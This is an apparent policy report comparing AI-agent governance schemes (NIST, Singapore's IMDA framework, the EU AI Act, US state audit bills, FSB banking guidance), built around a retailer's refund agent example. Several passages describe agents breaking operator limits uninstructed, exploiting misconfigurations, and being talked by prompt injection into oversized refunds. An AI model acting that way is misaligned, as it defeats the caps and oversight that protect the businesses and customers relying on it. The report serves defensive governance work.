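| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
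| AIC4, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Every row adds up to 247, the number of controls in the matrix, so the table measures how much of the matrix each framework covers. The 70 in the AIUC-1 row is 28% of the matrix, so a retailer that implemented all 247 controls could not use that figure to work out what share of AIUC-1 it had met.

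A "full gap" can also reflect a difference in purpose. Bregkou attributes 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps to subjects, such as physical security and human resources, that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Of the remaining 150 controls, 70 (47%) have no gap and only 7 (5%) have a full one. Even a gap within AI security may mean only that two standards address the same danger differently. One of the seven, AIS-15, requires a way for the model to distinguish instructions from data, as a defence against prompt injection, but a company could meet it with a mechanism that fails under attack. AIUC-1 relies on adversarial tests instead.

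A "no gap" rating needs equally careful reading. ISO/IEC 42001 has only 38 annex controls, yet it is rated as having no gap for 145 of the matrix's controls and a full gap for only five. This is probably because a general duty, such as treating the risks of an AI system, can match many specific measures. But an organisation can fulfil the general duty without taking every measure matched to it. NIST's crosswalk had the same weakness when it linked an inventory of AI systems to controls on documenting resources.

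Matches are also often one-to-many. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, an outside mapping of an earlier version of the matrix, links one NIST control on managing accounts to eleven controls in the matrix. If the retailer met only one of the eleven, such as a control on reviewing access, it would cover only part of the NIST control.

A mapping compares the text of controls and doesn't show how an auditor would test them. For example, someone might match AIS-11 with D003 in AIUC-1 because both limit what agents may do. An auditor could check AIS-11 at the retailer by reading its policy on agents, whereas D003 calls for caps on transactions, which are then tested under AIUC-1 with attempts to break them. A brand that accepted AIS-11 in place of D003 would still not know whether the agent would pay out $201.

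Mappings also go out of date. Bregkou published hers on 14 July 2026 using AIUC-1's second-quarter version, and the next release is dated 15 July.

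## Government guidance on agents from the United States and Singapore

The governments of the United States and Singapore publish voluntary guidance on AI agents, and neither certifies the companies that follow it. The work on agents by the US agency NIST still consists mostly of drafts and plans. Singapore's framework is complete enough to use and gives concrete advice, such as when a person should approve an agent's action and how to notice that the person has stopped reading the requests.

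### NIST's general framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for all kinds of AI systems. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out how it uses AI and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to treat first and acts on them. Each function breaks down into outcomes, such as having an inventory of AI systems, and the organisation chooses how to reach them.

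The retailer might identify oversized refunds as a risk under Map, count them under Measure and put a $200 cap in the payment system under Manage. It could instead tell the agent not to refund more than $200 and accept the remaining risk.

### NIST's work on agents

Recent NIST documents say "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones say "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page, attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. In December 2026 the work stood as follows:

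| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final, but not specific to agents |
| Control overlays for single and multiple agents | Proposed in August 2025 | Announced only, with no draft |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | A programme of work, not a standard |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Draft; comments closed in April |
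| Ten tenets for agent identity | October 2026 | Published as a blog post |
| Practice guide on agent identity | No date | Announced only |
| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | October 2026 | Finished (version 1.0), mainly for AI developers |

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It promises "voluntary guidelines" based on studies of gaps in existing standards, but the initiative itself contains nothing for a company to comply with.

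The work on identity is further along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. Candidates include OAuth, which lets a program act with limited permission, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. With both, the retailer's log could show that the refund agent made a payment on a particular employee's authority, and the retailer could remove all the agent's accounts when retiring it.

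Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the first project would not cover a customer's AI agent that asks the retailer's agent for a refund.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also separate an agent's permissions from its decisions, so if a customer talks the refund agent into attempting a $201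 payment, the agent's permissions should still block the payment.

NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is due at the end of the project, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk on 10 November, still called the project "planned".

The overlays could matter more to auditors. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. According to Digital Health Insights, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents, such as coding assistants, and one for groups of agents that coordinate their work. So far it has released only an annotated outline, for predictive AI. The overlays will also concentrate on protecting information and its users. They would probably cover an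 agent that issues an oversized refund, but might not cover one that turns down valid complaints.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, is the finished text on incidents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the advice, including sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, building ways to stop an agent quickly and using independent external auditors. The guidance also advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The retailer's old direct connection to its payment system is an example of such a misconfiguration.

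The text defines a "control incident" as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that no one, not even an attacker, instructed. A $201 refund that a customer obtained through prompt injection would therefore not count. The retailer would need to record both kinds of failure, because it loses the same money either way. NIST also plans guidance on incidents with autonomous agents and on monitoring and logging, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but has not issued it.

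### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the government statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) applies to companies that build their own agents and those that buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of users.

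Before deploying an agent, a company should judge how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes become more likely as the agent gets more freedom, harder tasks and more contact with untrusted material. Several of these factors make the refund agent risky, since it moves money and reads messages from strangers.

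The company then limits the agent's tools and data to what the task needs. IMDA prefers fixed limits in the surrounding software to instructions that the agent might not follow. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total payment, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The retailer's payment system could enforce the $200 cap in the same way, without special hardware.

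IMDA's advice on identity is more specific than NIST's draft. Each agent should have:

- a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically (an option under AIUC-1)
- a link to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it
- a record of whether it is acting independently or for a particular user
- an entry in a central system that issues identities, tracks permissions and removes identities that nobody needs.

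Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and stay with the agent that received them. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An employee who may refund up to $100 could not set the agent's limit at $200.

IMDA also suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security staff set basic safeguards and test them, and users follow the rules and report faults. If a supplier provides the agent, the contract should specify each side's duties. If the supplier cannot offer features such as logs of tool calls, the company should consider another product or a narrower use.

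### Choosing an approval point

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add their own limits. It lists payments as irreversible, but accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything, and describes an arrangement in which they approve only payments above a set amount. Without such a threshold, the recommendation would require a person to approve all 30,000 of the refund agent's yearly refunds, or about 120 every working day.

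Dayos, an automation company, faced a similar choice with its internal IT requests. It scored each type by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was feasible. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer regularly audits some of the automated decisions.

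The retailer could sort its refunds in the same way. In money terms, a review is worthwhile if:

chance the refund is wrong × amount × share the retailer cannot recover × chance the reviewer catches the error > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, a careful reviewer catches 80% of those, and a three-minute review costs $1.50. If the retailer can't recover a card refund, the break-even amount is:

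$1.50 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.8) ≈ $94

Store credit is easier to reverse, because the retailer can cancel it until the customer spends it. If the retailer recovers half of the wrongly issued credit on average, the break-even amount doubles to about $188. With rounded figures, its rules might be:

| Refund | Can the retailer reverse it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit up to $200 | Often | The agent, with later checks on a sample |
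| Card refund up to $100 | Rarely | The agent, with later checks on a sample |
| Card refund of more than $100, up to $200 | Rarely | A person approves the agent's proposal |
| Third refund to one customer in a month, up to $200 | Depends on the type | A person approves the agent's proposal |
| Any refund above $200 | Depends on the type | A person handles it; the payment system rejects the agent's request |

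If a fifth of all refunds were card refunds above $100, a reviewer would get 24 requests a day, or a little over an hour's work. The amounts must be totalled per order so that split refunds count too. The calculation leaves out harms other than lost money, such as a customer's anger when the agent rejects a valid complaint.

NIST has no comparable method. Its tenets bring people in when the stakes rise, but each organisation has to decide when that is.

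### Reviewers who approve by habit

The calculation above depends on a careful reviewer. If the reviewer approves almost everything and catches only 20% of wrong refunds, the break-even amount for a card refund rises to $375, which is above the agent's $200 cap, so the reviews would cost more than they saved.

IMDA attributes habitual approval to alert fatigue and to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. It recommends regular audits of the reviewers and suggests measuring how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond.

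A low override rate can mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer misses them. Suppose a reviewer approves 500 refunds in a row. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the chance that all 500 were right is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000, so the reviewer has almost certainly let errors through. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 61%, and the reviewer may have done nothing wrong. To interpret the override rate, the retailer needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate, perhaps from a second person who rechecks a sample. The retailer could test the reviewer more directly by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

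Response times are easier to interpret. A reviewer who approves a refund in five seconds hasn't read a complaint that takes three minutes to assess. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, but if the whole team approves by habit, the unusual reviewer may be the only careful one.

Companies can also make habitual approval less likely. IMDA advises them to keep requests short, state the risk, and train reviewers in how agents fail. For high-risk actions, they can require a written reason. Tencent's coding assistant lets its agent read files freely but requires approval before it changes them. Users can give standing approval to some commands, but a suspicious command can still trigger a new request. Fewer requests should leave reviewers more attention for the important ones. If no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

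NIST's framework covers human oversight in general terms. In NIST's concept paper on identity, Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's action to the human who authorised it. Such a link would show who approved a refund, for example, but not whether that person had read the complaint. The paper offers no way to detect when people approve actions out of habit.

### Testing, monitoring and users

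IMDA recommends that companies test an agent before release to check whether it completes its task, follows company procedures, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. It also recommends repeating the tests and testing agents together. In one of its examples, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent could pass its own tests, but a customer could still be promised a refund that never arrives.

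For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold. For the refund agent, that would mean trying to get a $201 refund.

After release, the company should introduce the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and decide in advance what each type of alert will trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until someone has looked into it. IMDA advises a fresh review after model updates and changes to tools. This is broader than AIUC-1, whose examples of changes that need approval don't include adding a new tool.

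The last part of the framework covers users. The retailer's customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who work with the agent need training, and enough practice to handle refunds themselves when it is unavailable.

### The three questions

Both governments recommend some kind of list to help companies find their agents. NIST's general framework includes an inventory of AI systems, and the central identity system that IMDA recommends should help a company track its agents and spot anomalies. IMDA also names "agent sprawl", the spread of agents without central management, as a risk. But a script on a customer service laptop or an online service used by marketing may have no identity in that system, and IMDA does not explain how to find such agents.

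IMDA's guidance is stronger on monitoring, because it links alerts to specific responses and gives priority to risky actions such as payments. But like ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, it sets no deadline for noticing a $201 refund. NIST's work on agent identity would make logs more useful by showing which agent acted and for whom.

IMDA is also clearer on enforcement. It recommends building the limit into the payment system, testing it, and keeping a way to take the agent offline. The NIST tenets are similar but leave the technical details to a guide that does not exist yet.

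### Speed and verification

Supporters of guidance can argue that it keeps up with the technology better than formal standards do. For example, IMDA revised Singapore's framework within four months and added practices that companies had tried, whereas SOC 2 examinations still rely on criteria from 2017. But NIST had not produced a draft of its agent overlays more than a year after proposing them. AIUC updates its standard every quarter and still issues certificates, so a scheme can change quickly and keep outside checks.

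Nobody verifies whether companies follow the guidance. IMDA's case studies are useful illustrations, but they rely largely on what companies report about their own systems, and some of those companies sell the products they describe. Compliance is also hard to audit because much of the advice concerns what organisations "should consider". A retailer that considered a technical cap and decided against it could claim to have followed the framework.

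The objection is decisive for a buyer who wants proof, but it matters less to a retailer deciding where to put its approval point. IMDA's text is more helpful for that decision than the wording of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Use by auditors and buyers

Pillsbury, a US law firm, calls NIST's general framework the "lodestar" for many organisations' AI governance and notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards. A buyer can ask a supplier to describe its practices under the framework's four functions, though the answer would be a self-assessment. Pillsbury expected NIST's work on agents to influence procurement later. Without an overlay for agents, auditors have no detailed NIST controls written specifically for these systems.

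Singapore's framework does not seem to have become a set of audit criteria either. The closest example among its case studies is an outside test of an agent system at City Developments Limited, a property company. Knovel, an AI consultancy, used seven accounts across four areas of the business to check whether users could extract data they were not allowed to see. City Developments had made data leakage a priority risk, and the test was meant to check its access limits, not its adherence to the framework.

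A buyer could still turn parts of IMDA's advice into contract terms specific enough for an accountant to test. For instance, a brand could require the retailer to enforce the $200 cap in its payment system, have a person approve card refunds above $100, and report override rates and response times every quarter.

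## The EU AI Act and US state audit laws

The EU AI Act is binding, while ISO/IEC 42001 certification and Singapore's framework are voluntary. Breaking the Act's rules for high-risk systems could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. These rules require logs, human oversight and a managed process for building the system, and they will not apply before December 2027. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that helps the retailer hire staff would be.

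### When an agent is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

Refunds are not on the Annex III list. Its entries for "essential services" cover public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, not shops. According to Mondaq, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 say that a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The amount of money makes no difference, so raising the agent's limit from $200 to $20,000 would not bring it under the rules. But if the retailer had the agent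 decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness and would probably be high-risk.

For now, the Act's main requirement for the refund agent is that customers know they are dealing with AI. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Suppose the retailer has shops in the EU and buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, invites the best to an interview and emails rejections to the rest. Annex III of the Act covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The company that supplies the agent is its *provider*, and the retailer is its *deployer*.

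The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. An agent that ranks candidates by their personal history would almost certainly be profiling them. A provider whose system qualifies for the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

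Under the draft guidelines, the agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves every decision, because the approval does not change the agent's purpose. The supplier also could not avoid high-risk status by dividing the work among separate programs that read applications, rank them and send the emails. The guidelines treat these programs as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

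### The hiring agent's logs and overseers

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU set these later dates in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the duties fall on the provider.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Except for remote biometric identification, the article does not list what each entry must contain. If the hiring agent's log recorded the time of every rejection but not the score or the agent's version, an investigator would struggle to find out when the agent began marking down people with career gaps.

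Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

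The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the agent or specify steps for the retailer to take.

A stop button may be of little use if the agent acts faster than anyone checks its work. Suppose the hiring agent handles 40 applications an hour around the clock and a fault makes it reject everyone with a foreign qualification. A recruiter who checks it once a day could find 960 applications processed since the last check. The recruiter can stop the agent and write to the rejected candidates, but some may have taken other jobs by then. If the agent held its rejections until a recruiter released them, the recruiter could catch the fault before any email went out. Article 14 does not explicitly require this design, but a provider that left it out would have to explain why reviewing decisions about people's jobs afterwards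 was enough.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the agent, managing its risks, controlling changes, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. The procedures must also set out who is responsible for what.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the retailer. The retailer must use the hiring agent according to the supplier's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the agent and, if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk as the Act defines it, suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell candidates that it uses the agent, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

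The retailer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a candidate rejected in January complained in September, the retailer might already have lawfully deleted the record. A retailer that expects discrimination claims would be wise to keep its logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

Some agents may remain exempt from these duties after December 2027. Legal 500 describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the supplier launched the hiring agent in November 2027 and did not change its design, the retailer could apparently use it without following the high-risk rules. Few agents stay unchanged for long, but it is unclear whether a new underlying model or an extra tool would count as a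 significant design change. The retailer should ask its supplier how it will treat such updates.

For most Annex III systems, including those used in employment, the EU AI Act requires the provider to check its own compliance, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. A hiring agent can therefore go on sale without an outside auditor examining it. The mark means more than an ordinary self-assessment, because authorities can investigate later and a false declaration carries legal risk, but it does not prove that the system was independently tested.

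### How a standard creates a presumption

The Act's requirements are broad, so a provider may not know how detailed a log must be for an authority to accept it. Harmonised standards are meant to settle such questions. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to turn a legal requirement into technical specifications. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

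Under Article 40, a provider that follows such a standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. Providers may use other methods, but then they must themselves show that they meet the requirements.

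One objection is that this gives committees of experts, many of them from industry, a large say in what the law means in practice. The Commission's review is a partial safeguard, and an authority can still rebut the presumption. But it would have to do so case by case, so a weak standard could protect many weak systems before anyone corrected the standard.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal reference took effect on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the standard's presumption of conformity applies to Article 17.

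| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Provider's quality management | Published and referenced in the Official Journal | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent to national members for comment in May 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Published in 2023 | None |

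A supplier that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have sound procedures, but an authority could still find that the hiring agent's logs are not detailed enough or that nobody can stop the agent in time. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", but it changes less for the agent's overseers.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the human-oversight draft as requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The logging draft has a similar scope. Both are therefore aimed mainly at the supplier, and the retailer would use them mostly to judge what it has bought.

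The logging standard could be ready in time. EN 18286 went out for comment as a draft in October 2025, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal a year later. At the same pace, the logging standard's reference would appear around May 2027, about seven months before the duties begin. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

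These delays were one reason for the Digital Omnibus. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers say that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But they set fixed dates, so the hiring agent's supplier must comply with Articles 12 and 14 in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist.

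### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth in the EU

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the Official Journal does not list that standard under the Act. The European edition published in 2026 does not change this, because adopting an international standard in Europe is a separate decision from recognising it as a way to comply with a law.

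The Commission's reason is that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, treats quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of a provider. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring agent's supplier could make faster recruitment its main objective and decide that a small risk of unfair rejections was acceptable. Under the draft, the supplier would have to start from the Act's requirements, including those that protect candidates' fundamental rights.

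A supplier that already holds the certificate can still save a good deal of work. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and both texts cover responsibilities, staff competence, documents and regular reviews. The supplier could probably reuse its training records, its list of who approves what and much of its procedure for internal audits. The draft also allows providers to build the requirements into existing processes, so the supplier does not need a second management system.

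The supplier would need to do more on subjects specific to the Act. The draft has separate clauses on monitoring AI systems after sale, reporting serious incidents, and having a strategy for complying with the Act. An internal procedure for correcting mistakes, for example, would not be enough if it didn't say when to notify the authorities.

The certificate can also serve as evidence where no harmonised standard exists yet. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that providers may cite ISO/IEC standards in their technical documentation but must show how these connect to the legal requirements. He calls this a heavier burden of proof. For the hiring agent's logs, the supplier might cite its event-log control under ISO/IEC 42001 and explain, entry by entry, how the logs serve the purposes in Article 12.

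EN 18286 is written for providers, so it is of little direct use to the retailer, which is a deployer. ISO/IEC 42001 suits the retailer better. A company that already assigns someone to each AI system and checks that staff use it as intended has done part of what Article 26 requires. The retailer would still have to show that the recruiter overseeing the hiring agent has the authority to stop the agent.

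### Audit laws in Illinois and California

US states have focused on AI developers and their auditors. Illinois SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers, which train the most advanced AI models, to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028. This goes further than the AI Act's rules for the hiring agent, which don't require an outside check. But the audit covers the developer, so it would provide no information about the retailer's $200 refund limit.

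California's SB 813 and AB 1405 were both introduced as bills in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Like the EU's presumption of conformity, this rewards developers for following an approved route. As with other certifiers, fees could make these organisations lenient, and an injured person could lose their claim as a result.

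The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by those enrolled. A public record of complaints could discourage auditors from being lenient with clients that choose them, as clients do under AIUC-1 and SOC 2. Enrolment alone would not show that an auditor knows how to test an agent.

All three measures concern developers or auditors. None requires an ordinary company that deploys agents, such as the retailer, to have those agents audited.

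### Discovery, monitoring and enforcement

The AI Act's oversight articles do not explicitly require a company to search for its agents, but the duties apply even to agents that nobody has registered. The retailer's unregistered delivery planner may well be high-risk if its purpose includes assigning routes to drivers based on their past speed, because Annex III includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour. If staff built the agent, the retailer would be its provider as well as its deployer, and would need logs, a design that allows oversight and a quality management system, even if it did not know the agent existed. The threat of a fine gives the retailer a strong reason to search for such agents, but the EU database will not help because it contains only what providers register. The US state measures do not address how companies should find unregistered agents.

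The Act has stricter monitoring rules than the voluntary schemes for the agents it covers. It makes logging and monitoring legal duties, and Article 73 generally requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Discriminatory rejections by the hiring agent could qualify, because the definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, like the other schemes, the Act sets no fixed deadline for noticing an incident.

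The Act relies heavily on people for enforcement. Article 14 requires a means of overriding and stopping a high-risk agent, and Article 26 requires the overseers to have real authority, whereas AIUC-1 makes several of its provisions on human intervention optional. The Act is less specific about technical limits on individual actions. It leaves the provider to work out from the risks which actions a hiring agent must be unable to take, such as sending a rejection that no recruiter has seen. Neither the Act's high-risk rules nor the state measures require the refund agent to have a cap in the payment system or a person who can stop a $201 refund.

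## How buyers use certificates: the case of financial firms

A bank that buys an AI agent stays accountable for how the agent treats its customers, whatever certificates the vendor holds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published guidance in 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI. Certificates can save a bank some of the work the guidance recommends, but they don't cover the bank's own settings, connections and staff.

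Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads a customer's transactions, exchanges messages with the customer and is allowed to credit up to $500 to the account. The vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate.

### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB released a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Singapore's IMDA, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). The FSB published the final version on 15 October.

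The guidance is not binding. The FSB calls the twelve practices a "menu" and expects more of a large bank using AI in critical functions than of a small firm using it for minor tasks. But in its summary of the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors. A bank that ignored them might have to explain why.

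Four practices cover governance. The board decides how much risk to accept from AI and can prohibit some uses. The bank's board, for example, might let the agent credit accounts but not close them. AIUC notes that the draft also separates testing and audit from development, so the team that wants the agent should not be the only one to judge whether it is ready.

The draft warns about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without authorisation. Skadden advises firms to keep a central AI inventory, and one case study in the draft describes an inventory of individual agents with their tools and safeguards. Stephen T, who responded as an individual, wanted the FSB to move the main elements of that case study into the practices. The bank's auditors could start with an inventory.

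The FSB recommends testing performance before release and monitoring it afterwards, in proportion to the importance and risk of each use. According to AIUC, the draft has firms examine an agent's actions as well as the outcome. If the bank's agent settled a dispute correctly after opening another customer's statement, a test of the outcome alone would miss the breach.

The practice on third parties covers a vendor's performance, transparency, data quality and own suppliers, and what the bank would do if the service stopped. The FSB warns that vendors may change the model a product runs on without adequate notice. It is also concerned that if many firms depend on the same few suppliers, a single fault could affect them all. A certificate for one vendor's agent would not reveal that risk. In its summary of this practice, AIUC mentions certificates alongside contractual rights to audit the vendor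 and pooled audits, in which several firms examine a supplier together.

### Advice on agents

The draft points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. If the bank's agent took 200 steps to settle a complicated dispute, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

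Many of those errors would be harmless, but a person could not realistically check every step to find the harmful ones. The FSB's draft practice on human oversight therefore favours "human-in-command" for agents, where people set the limits and safeguards but don't approve each decision, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. As the number of agents grows, the FSB expects firms to use other AI systems to monitor them and alert staff when an agent exceeds its limits. This could help, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

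The draft recommended that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold, as The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported. It also recommended listing prohibited actions and giving each agent its own identity, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

The final version goes further. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The bank could require approval for any credit above $200, a customer's third dispute in a month, and any account its fraud team is watching. It would have to choose these triggers itself, because AIUC-1 makes human approval of tool calls optional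 and sets no amounts.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final text explains that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

Dropping the comparison was sensible, because a manager can reasonably trust an employee more after five good years, but an agent's good record may lose much of its value when the vendor replaces the model.

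### Whether a vendor's certificate is enough

AIUC asked the FSB to add a warning to the practice on third parties that certificates and similar documents from a provider can inform a buyer's checks but do not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC wanted firms to validate each use themselves and, where appropriate, obtain an independent review.

AIUC's proposal partly conflicts with its commercial interest in third-party assurance, because it advises buyers not to rely on a certificate alone. But the proposal would also increase demand for independent reviews of individual deployments, though AIUC would let a bank's own control staff do these reviews if they were competent and separate from the developers.

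The argument does not depend on AIUC's authority. DX Research Group, another respondent, makes a similar point about agents that carry out transactions. Such an agent's actions depend on its model, instructions, tools, memory, current data and execution rules, and a fault can arise in any of them. The buyer supplies many of these. Even with excellent controls, the vendor of the disputes agent might be unable to stop the bank from connecting the agent to the wrong ledger.

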